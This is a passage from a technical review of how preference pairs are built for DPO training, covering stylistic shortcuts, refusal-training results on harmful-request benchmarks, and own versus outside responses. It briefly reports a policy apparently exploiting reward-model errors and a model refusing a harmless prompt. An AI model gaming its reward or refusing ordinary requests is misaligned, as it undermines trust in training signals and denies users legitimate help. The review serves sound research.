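Two fixed models also differ in their habits, and these differences do not average out because every pair compares the same two models. Suppose model A opens 80% of its replies to grieving users with "I'm so sorry", model B does so in 20%, and the dataset always prefers A. In 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) only the winner has the opening, in 4% (0.2 × 0.2) only the loser does, and in the other 32% both or neither do. Picking the reply with the opening, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the winner 64% + 16% = 80% of the time without judging how well either reply comforts the user.

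Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove the general rule. If the winning model shows a feature with probability p_A and the losing model with p_B, the feature alone identifies the winner with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_A - p_B|$$

More prompts don't reduce this accuracy, and several habits together raise it. With three independent habits as strong as the opening phrase, a reader who counts them would pick the winner 94% of the time. Once the policy has learned A's habits, it can learn little more from most pairs.

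The accuracy falls if A sometimes loses. If A wins a share w of the comparisons, the opening phrase identifies the winner with accuracy ½ + ½(2w − 1)(p_A − p_B). If A wins 70% of the time, as Gemma did under the reward model's labels, the accuracy is 62%. If A wins 50% of the time, the phrase predicts the winner no better than chance.

A feature can also be balanced overall and still offer a shortcut. If mathematics prompts and letter prompts are equally common, and A uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its letters while B does the opposite, each uses headings in half its responses. But if A always wins, a mathematics answer with headings is the winner 90% of the time, and so is a letter without them. A model trained on these comparisons can easily tell mathematics from letters, so it can learn both rules.

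Huang and Goyal saw this kind of learning in their fixed-winner experiment. Of the ten tokens that became most common in Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses after training, five were pieces of emoji, and most of the others were formatting marks. The winning responses in the training data had far more of these than the losing ones. In another test, human solutions to grade-school math problems always beat the model's own. The trained model produced more digits and repeated nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

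Curci and colleagues also challenge the delta learning results. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, in which several models wrote the responses and a model judge ranked them. Its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the responses to the same prompts came from just one larger and one smaller model and were labeled only by model size, the average change over several such pairs was −0.1 points. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less or got worse with single-pair data. Using more models to write responses, still labeled only by size, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

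This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Geng and colleagues found and then replicated with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different generators and mostly different trained models, and neither tested the other's exact recipe. A developer could reasonably treat single-pair data as cheap but unreliable, and test it first on the model they plan to train.

### Pairs for refusing harmful requests

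Shortcuts may do the most damage when a model is being trained to refuse harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on 10,000 prompts, with response pairs from seven sources. They did this once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with safety prompts from SafeRLHF.

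On general prompts, the source hardly mattered. Each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that responses from several models improve general performance. Some individual benchmark scores changed more. Training one Mistral model on GPT-4o's responses instead of the original data raised its score for avoiding common falsehoods from 0.39 to 0.50 and lowered its score for general knowledge from 0.47 to 0.37. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they reveal little about how well the models write.

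To test safety, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful if the reply got a 5. A second measure counts an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". The table gives averages over the six models, and lower is better.

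| Winner and loser | Success, GPT-4o | Success, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best over worst from six small models | 28% | 63% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 74% |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 22% | 36% |
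| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |

In the "best over worst" rows, a reward model chose the pair. All six models were safest when trained on their own responses, according to GPT-4o's ratings, but on the keyword measure the pool of eleven models did as well or better for all six. The keyword measure probably misses some refusals that don't use a stock phrase, such as "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform", which a Llama 2 model trained on its own responses gave to a harmful request. The GPT-4o ratings are therefore more believable, though counting only the top score as harmful treats fairly harmful replies as safe.

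The three fixed-winner methods did worst on both measures. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to how easy it was to tell winners from losers. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to separate the two. With GPT-4o's responses as winners, it separated them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. With pairs of the model's own responses, the classifier's scores for winners and losers overlapped, and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate.

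Easy separation is a problem when the separating feature is unrelated to safety. But even in an ideal safety dataset, where a refusal would always beat a harmful answer, a classifier could separate them by the words "I cannot". Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to remove three unrelated features from the pairs in the table's first row. The model's attack success rate, originally 51%, was 49% after they matched the average length of winners and losers, 60% after they removed stray formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes lowered the rate much, so if the model had learned a shortcut, it was a subtler one.

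Wrong labels could also explain part of the result. The fixed-winner methods never check which response is safer. If the model already refuses a request, its refusal becomes the loser and training makes it less likely. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) warns of the same effect in training on facts, where the loser comes from the model itself and may be correct. The "best over worst" methods use a reward model, which guards against such labels.

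The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a special instruction, using each as the winner in safety pairs. The loser in both cases was the model's ordinary response. The developers adopted the model's own refusals.

### Rules for building pairs

A developer who draws on several sources should include pairs that each source wins and pairs that it loses, for every kind of prompt. If source A wins 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons with source B, keeping all 3,000 of B's wins and 3,000 of A's leaves 6,000 pairs in which A's habits no longer predict the winner. Giving B's wins more weight would have a similar effect without discarding pairs. Huang and Goyal's comparison of labels supports this rule, though their reward model both corrected wrong labels and broke the link between source and winner. Their mixed pairs were still split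 70/30, so the experiment did not test full balance.

Each source also needs to supply different kinds of reply. If only an outside model writes prayers, a believer who picks them also picks that model's openings and formatting, and the reward model can't separate her preference for prayers from a preference for that style. The developer can ask both models for religious and secular replies and put a prayer from each side by side.

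Matching candidates on length and format is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. *More is Less* matched average lengths but not the lengths within each pair, and this did not fix the safety problem. Choosing pairs with a small edit distance and a small log-probability gap improved results on chat benchmarks, by about 0.6 to 3 points on AlpacaEval.

Developers can hide the source of each response from raters by withholding model names, as Chatbot Arena does, removing phrases in which a model identifies itself, and shuffling the order. This stops raters from voting by reputation, but the responses keep their style, so the model in training can still learn it. Having one model rewrite every candidate would hide more of the stylistic differences, but it could replace unusual content with typical content. None of these experiments tested how either method affects the trained model.

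The last rule is to check before training how easily a classifier can tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The developer can train one on surface features only, such as length, headings, emoji and opening words, and test it on pairs it has not seen. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring, while 80% means that the model could learn mostly from style. A classifier that reads the whole response is harder to interpret, because it may be detecting qualities that raters rightly prefer. Wang, Chen and colleagues used one to explain their results, not to repair a dataset and train again. A developer who uses one for repair should not aim for pairs that no classifier can separate, since Llama-2-7B-Chat gained little when Huang and Goyal chose the two most similar responses to each prompt.

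## Responses from the model being trained versus responses from elsewhere

In several of the experiments above, the best pairs were those in which the model being trained wrote both responses. This makes sense if comparisons are meant to correct mistakes the model currently makes. Suppose a model tells 20% of grieving users that everything happens for a reason, and raters dislike the phrase. Many pairs of its own responses will contain the phrase, and training that cuts its frequency to 5% improves 15% of the model's replies to these users. If the pairs come from another model that often diagnoses users with depression, raters may reject every diagnosis. But if the model being trained makes such a diagnosis in only one reply in a thousand, training on those choices improves at most that one reply.

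Responses from elsewhere can include good replies that the model would never write, such as religious comfort when the model offers only secular advice, or a correct solution to a problem that a weak model always gets wrong. A developer therefore has to weigh collecting examples of the model's own mistakes against collecting good replies it misses, and experiments on this choice have reached opposite results for different models.

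### When fresh responses help

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues gave an early account of when a model benefits from training on responses from its current version. They began with a toy problem in which each response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and every string's reward is known exactly. In one version, the reference policy rarely produces the strings with the highest rewards, while in the other it already favours strings close to them. The researchers fixed the total number of samples and varied how often they drew new ones. Small, frequent batches from the latest policy did better than large, infrequent ones in both versions, but the difference was much smaller in the second.

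They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length. In one test, shorter was always better, so the best responses were far from what the model usually wrote. PPO reached them sooner with fresher samples. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, and freshness made little difference. In a third, shorter was better again, but the researchers cut short about 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the reward model learned mostly from text unlike the model's own. Fresh samples helped there too, and raised the reward model's score by more than in the first test. Fresh samples also gave better results in a final experiment, which used AlpacaFarm's general instructions, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and a reward model of human preferences in place of raters.

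This suggests that, for a model that offers religious comfort 5% of the time, a community wanting slightly warmer secular replies could train on old responses, while a community of believers would gain more from fresh ones. As the share of religious replies rises towards 28%, comparisons between fresh samples can be about which religious reply is best, as well as whether a reply is religious.

However, these experiments don't show that raters need to see fresh responses. In the language model tests, a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons scored the new samples. In the AlpacaFarm test, both responses in each comparison came from the reference policy. PPO also worked with somewhat outdated samples. It did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to a correction that limits the influence of outdated samples.

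The gain from training on the model's own responses can also be modest. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, once with DPO on the recorded responses and once with PPO on the model's own new ones. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average over six kinds of test. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. Fresh responses may explain only part of the 0.7 points, because the two methods also represent scores differently, which Song and colleagues' theory of coverage treats as an advantage for PPO.

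### Two rounds of training in every order

Sun and colleagues used DPO to compare the two sources of responses. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback and were written by 17 models. The model being trained wrote the other set, using the same prompts. PairRM, a ranking model used in place of human raters, labelled both sets. The researchers trained each model for two rounds, testing all four possible sequences of the two sources, and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

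The three main models had different starting points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a finished chat model that Meta had already put through preference training. Zephyr here means a version of Mistral-7B with only supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2 is a small model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
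| Others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| The model's own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Its own, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Its own, then its own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from others', while Zephyr gained 5.58 from its own and 12.65 from others'. Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best with others' responses in the first round and its own in the second, which beat using its own in both rounds by 14 points.

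Phi-2 hardly improved with any data. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, and most of the differences in Phi-2's column are too small to interpret. Most differences are also too small to interpret for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which never scored above 10%. Responses from elsewhere gave these two models a higher win rate than their own responses in all six comparisons, but Pythia got worse in the first round with either source.

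### Two proposed stages

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model knows little about what the rater rewards and seldom writes a high-scoring response, so it learns more from a varied set of outside responses than from its own. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model often writes good responses and gains more from comparing high-quality candidates. In this account, Phi-2 stays in the first stage, Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts in the second, and Zephyr moves from the first to the second after one round of training on outside responses. The researchers describe the change as gradual and suggest that blending the sources smoothly might work better than switching suddenly.

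To test whether variety and quality are what matter, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third set of responses and trained Zephyr on it. By their measurements, these responses were higher in quality than UltraFeedback's but less varied.

| Responses | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct's | 5.4 | 8.6 |
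| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own, so coming from a different model was not enough. Something else about UltraFeedback's responses must have helped. It may have been their variety, as Sun and colleagues conclude. But a pool of 17 models of very different strength also produces pairs with a wide gap in quality, and Geng and colleagues found that wider gaps give larger gains up to a point. The experiment changed the source of the responses without varying quality and variety separately, so it cannot rule out the quality gap as the explanation.

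The quality explanation doesn't fully fit the second round either. After its first round, Zephyr had a win rate of 20.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its responses were probably a little worse than Llama's, but they still produced a gain 4 points larger. This suggests that a model in the second round benefits from training on its own responses for reasons other than their quality.

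### Counting wins to choose a source

A developer needs to know which stage a model is in before paying for a training run. Sun and colleagues propose a test that uses only comparisons. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses from the model and two from the outside source, and the rater compares each model response with each outside response. If the outside responses win most of the comparisons across all prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on the outside responses. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses.

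The reasoning starts from an ideal source that produces each response with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the rater's score for it. Nobody can calculate how far a real source is from this ideal, so the researchers measure how often the source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the rater. They assume that a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own response than to one from a very different source. Under this assumption, a source's ranking agrees with the rater's whenever the rater prefers that source's response, so the better source is the one whose responses the rater prefers more often.

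At the start of training, the model's own responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (A table caption in the paper defines this score as the share won by outside responses, but only the opposite definition fits the algorithm and the results.) Zephyr's score rose to 66% after a round of training on outside responses, and its next round went better with its own responses.

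Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr scored 58% on the test but gained more from others' responses (8.5 points) than from its own (5.5 points). Sun and colleagues explain that Zephyr's responses were slightly worse than UltraFeedback's, because they won only 46% of comparisons under a second measure that adjusts for length. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it implies that the test can fail if the rater favors long responses.

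The test's record of 14 out of 15 is also less impressive than it looks. For the four models other than Zephyr, the same source was better from every starting point, so those 12 cases amount to four. The better source changed with the starting point only for Zephyr, and the test was right in two of those three cases.

The test measures only average quality, although the first stage is supposed to need variety. An outside model that writes polished secular replies would pass. Human writers whose replies include prayers but also typos might fail, even though their replies would add more variety to the data.

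### Quality against distance from the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, describe the choice as a balance between the quality of responses and how unfamiliar they are to the model in training. They measure quality with the reward model ArmoRM. For familiarity they use a consistency weight from earlier work:

$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{c_t}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and p_t is the model's probability for the token at position t, given the text before it. The denominator c_t is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position, which equals the sum of its squared token probabilities. If the model gives "time" a probability of 0.8 and "God" 0.2 at a position, c_t is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Text that uses "God" a fifth of the time at such positions gets a weight of about 0.89, and text that uses it half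 the time gets about 0.59. In the experiments, a model's own responses usually got weights above 0.9, and other models' responses usually got about 0.6 or less.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with only supervised fine-tuning, in a setup much like Zephyr's. They sampled five responses to each prompt, either from the model itself or from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and paired the best with the worst. Training on Qwen's responses gave a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval. Two models with more tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, did better with their own responses, even though the reward model ArmoRM scored Qwen's higher. The researchers attribute the difference to unfamiliar text harming lightly tuned models less.

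Both studies found that lightly tuned versions of Mistral-7B gain more from other sources' responses, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gains more from its own. But the size of Llama's extra gain varied a great deal.

### Why the results differ

The table shows gains in points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The first two rows come from Sun and colleagues and the rest from Wang, Li and colleagues.

| Model in training | Outside source | Gain from own responses | Gain from outside responses |
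|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback's 17 models | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Zephyr | UltraFeedback's 17 models | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-72B | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B | 20.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Athene-70B | 20.5 | 9.3 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct appears in two studies. In the first, its own responses gave it three times the gain of UltraFeedback's, which mostly came from weaker models of 2023. In the second, they gave only about 5% more than Qwen2.5-72B's, so a better outside source almost closed the gap. Gains from both its own and outside responses were also much larger in the second study, probably in part because it picked the best and worst of five responses. The last two rows show that a source's size is a poor guide to the gain from its responses, since Llama-3.3-70B and Athene-70B have about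 the same number of parameters but gave very different gains.

Matrenok and colleagues found the same influence of quality within one study. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four algorithms on either a dataset's responses or new ones from the starting model. Most of the algorithms did best with the original responses in Magpie-Air, which came from a stronger model. The responses in UltraFeedback were worse than the starting models' own, and most of the algorithms did best after replacing them. Supervised fine-tuning on each dataset's preferred responses gives a rough idea of the difference in quality. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 18.1 to 23.0 with Magpie-Air and lowered it to 9.8 with UltraFeedback.

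Which responses work better also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the algorithm that Matrenok and colleagues propose did better on the model's own responses than on those in Magpie-Air, which come from a stronger model. With β at 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best result of any setting. A strong penalty keeps a policy from moving far towards text it seldom writes, so it probably also limits what the policy can learn from such text. The researchers warn that the weak penalty suits narrow tasks and would be unstable in large training pipelines. Song and colleagues' HyPO uses both sources, training on outside pairs but measuring drift on the model's own samples.

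Which source of responses works better can also depend on the language and task. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs in seven European languages. The model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the winner and one of the worse ones as the loser. They then repeated the training with responses from another model, aya-3B, and tested both versions on EuroEval, which covers reading comprehension, knowledge, grammar and common sense.

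EuroLLM-9B's largest gain in any language was 3.6 points with its own responses, in Italian, and 1.7 points with aya-3B's, in Danish. In the multilingual setting that produced the 1.7-point gain, its own responses improved Danish by only 1.1 points. Averaged over the seven languages in that setting, the gain was about 0.4 points with its own responses and about 0.2 with aya-3B's, a difference small enough to be noise.

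The authors conclude that what matters is who wrote the responses, not their quality, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B and scored lower on EuroEval in every language, so its responses were probably worse. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B, so its 64 responses were probably less varied. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether responses from an outside source stronger than EuroLLM-9B would have worked better or worse than EuroLLM-9B's own.

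The small gains may be due more to the tests than to the language. Ivison and colleagues trained on 14 preference datasets, and none changed factual knowledge scores by more than about a point. EuroEval tests a good deal of factual knowledge, while AlpacaEval judges open-ended answers, which preference training changes much more. On open-ended prompts, EuroLLM-9B trained on its own responses beat its starting version in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% under one model judge and 51% to 57% under another.

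Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared fixed responses from the starting model with fresh ones sampled throughout training. On the Danish tests, the fixed responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while the fresh ones left it within 0.2 points of the start. They suggest that the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model that scored its responses. They tried one method on one language with fewer samples per prompt, and call the result suggestive. It still qualifies the argument for fresh responses, because their usefulness depends on how accurately they are scored.

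### What the labels leave out

Reward models chose the winners in most of these experiments, and the researchers mostly measured win rates and benchmark scores. The better source could be different with human raters. Reward models are less accurate on responses from unfamiliar sources, so some outside responses may have looked less useful because a reward model misranked them. Human labels would avoid this problem, but they take longer to collect, so raters may be judging responses from an older version of the model.

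Win rates are also a poor measure of variety. A model's average win rate can rise while it stops producing a kind of reply that a minority of users prefer, and this can easily happen when it is trained in rounds on its own responses.

### A minority style over several rounds

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs have some style, such as religious comfort. In each round, the model independently writes two responses to each prompt, and a rater picks one. When only one of the two has the style, raters choose that one 30% of the time. The next version of the model copies the winners, so it uses the style as often as the winning responses did.

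Both responses have the style in 4% of pairs, and then the winner has it whatever the rater does. In another 32% of pairs, exactly one has it, and it wins 30% of the time, which adds 9.6%. The next model's share is therefore 13.6%. In general, if the share is s and the style wins a fraction w of the mixed pairs, the next share is

$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,w$$

With w at 0.3, the share falls from 20% to about 14%, 9% and 6% in three rounds, and to about 0.2% after ten. Once s is small, each round multiplies it by about 2w, which is 0.6 here, so the share falls towards zero for any w below one half. If 30% of raters always choose the style and the rest never do, the model ends up almost never producing the style that the 30% prefer.

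This is a simplified model. A real policy does not copy the winners exactly, and its responses to one prompt tend to be alike, so fewer pairs are mixed than in this model. Slocum and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy suggests that real training can reduce the style's share much faster. With a 30% win rate, a single round cuts the share from 20% to about 10% when β is 1, and to about 0.005% when β is 0.1. The simplified model is still useful for showing how the evidence about the style disappears. Among 10,000 pairs, 3,200 are mixed in the first round and about 1,070 in the fourth. With four candidates per prompt, the share of sets that contain the style at least once drops from 59% to 21% over the same rounds.

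The lost evidence limits what the developer can do later. For example, a developer who decides after three rounds to fit a separate reward model for religious users will have about a third as many informative comparisons as at the start. Keeping the first round's data would help, though it compares replies from an older model.

### Mixing the sources

A developer can combine both kinds of responses by training first on responses from elsewhere and then on the model's own. Sun and colleagues note that some developers already use outside responses as a warm-up, while others train only on the model's own, and that there is little guidance on which to do. In their experiments, the warm-up worked best for Zephyr, but it left Llama-3-8B-Instruct 4 points below where two rounds on its own responses did. The warm-up did far more harm to Llama with SLiC-HF, a training method that uses a different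 loss from DPO. Llama's win rate fell from 28.9 after the first round to 12.7 after the second, about half of what it was before any preference training. The researchers suspect that the difference between the two methods is the cause, because DPO did not lead to a similar collapse.

The sources can also be mixed in fixed shares. Wang, Li and colleagues tested sets of four responses from the model and one from Qwen2.5-72B, using WPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to unfamiliar responses. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B scored 72.3, compared with 68.4 for ordinary DPO on its own responses, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.1, compared with 48.1. WPO probably caused Llama's low score, because Llama also did badly with WPO on a different mix of data but scored 50.6 with ordinary DPO on that mix. So this test is weak evidence on whether one outside response in five is a good share.

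Drawing a fixed share of responses from outside sources also slows the loss of a minority style. Suppose each pair in the simplified model has one response from the current policy and one from an outside source that uses the style 20% of the time in every round. If raters still choose the style in 30% of mixed pairs, its share falls to 14%, 11% and 10%, then settles just under 10% instead of vanishing. To hold the share at 20%, the outside source would have to use the style in about 37% of its responses. These figures assume that raters judge the style the same way whichever source it comes from. If the outside source's prayers are clumsy and win less often, the share settles lower.

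A single response can also come from both sources. In the main method of Wang, Li and colleagues, a stronger model writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens and the model being trained writes the rest. They had found that the reward model's score for the first 100 tokens of a response correlates with its score for the whole response (0.81), so a better opening should lead to a better response. For Gemma-2-9B, a short opening from Qwen2.5-72B closed most of the gap in average score between Gemma's own responses and Qwen's. The consistency weight was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Gemma's own responses and 0.54 for Qwen's.

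| Responses for DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| The model's own | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| Opening by Qwen, rest by the model | 50.6 | 71.9 |

Gains on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, were similar to the 2.5 and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval. The method also beat using either source alone on two other sets of prompts and with two stronger models. A little of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers sampled the rest of the response at a temperature of 0.6, rather than the 0.8 used for the model's own responses, and chose the length of the opening from three values. Having the model rewrite Qwen's whole response worked less well, and with DPO, the model trained on these rewrites scored no higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained on its own responses.

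In one of their examples, Gemma refused to answer a prompt that asked for a specific event, but described one when the response began with "A few years ago". An opening could probably also change the kind of reply. If the reply to the grieving user begins with "May your faith", the model will very likely continue with religious comfort in its own usual wording. Raters would then compare prayers and secular replies that share a vocabulary and formatting. Nobody in these studies used openings to vary the kind of reply.

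The published recipes described earlier also differ. Llama 3's recipe used only Meta's own current models, while Tülu 3's relied mostly on much larger models. For teaching refusals, *More is Less* and the Index developers favoured a model's own responses. Matrenok and colleagues say modern pipelines typically train in repeated rounds on newly sampled responses, with a fairly strong penalty.
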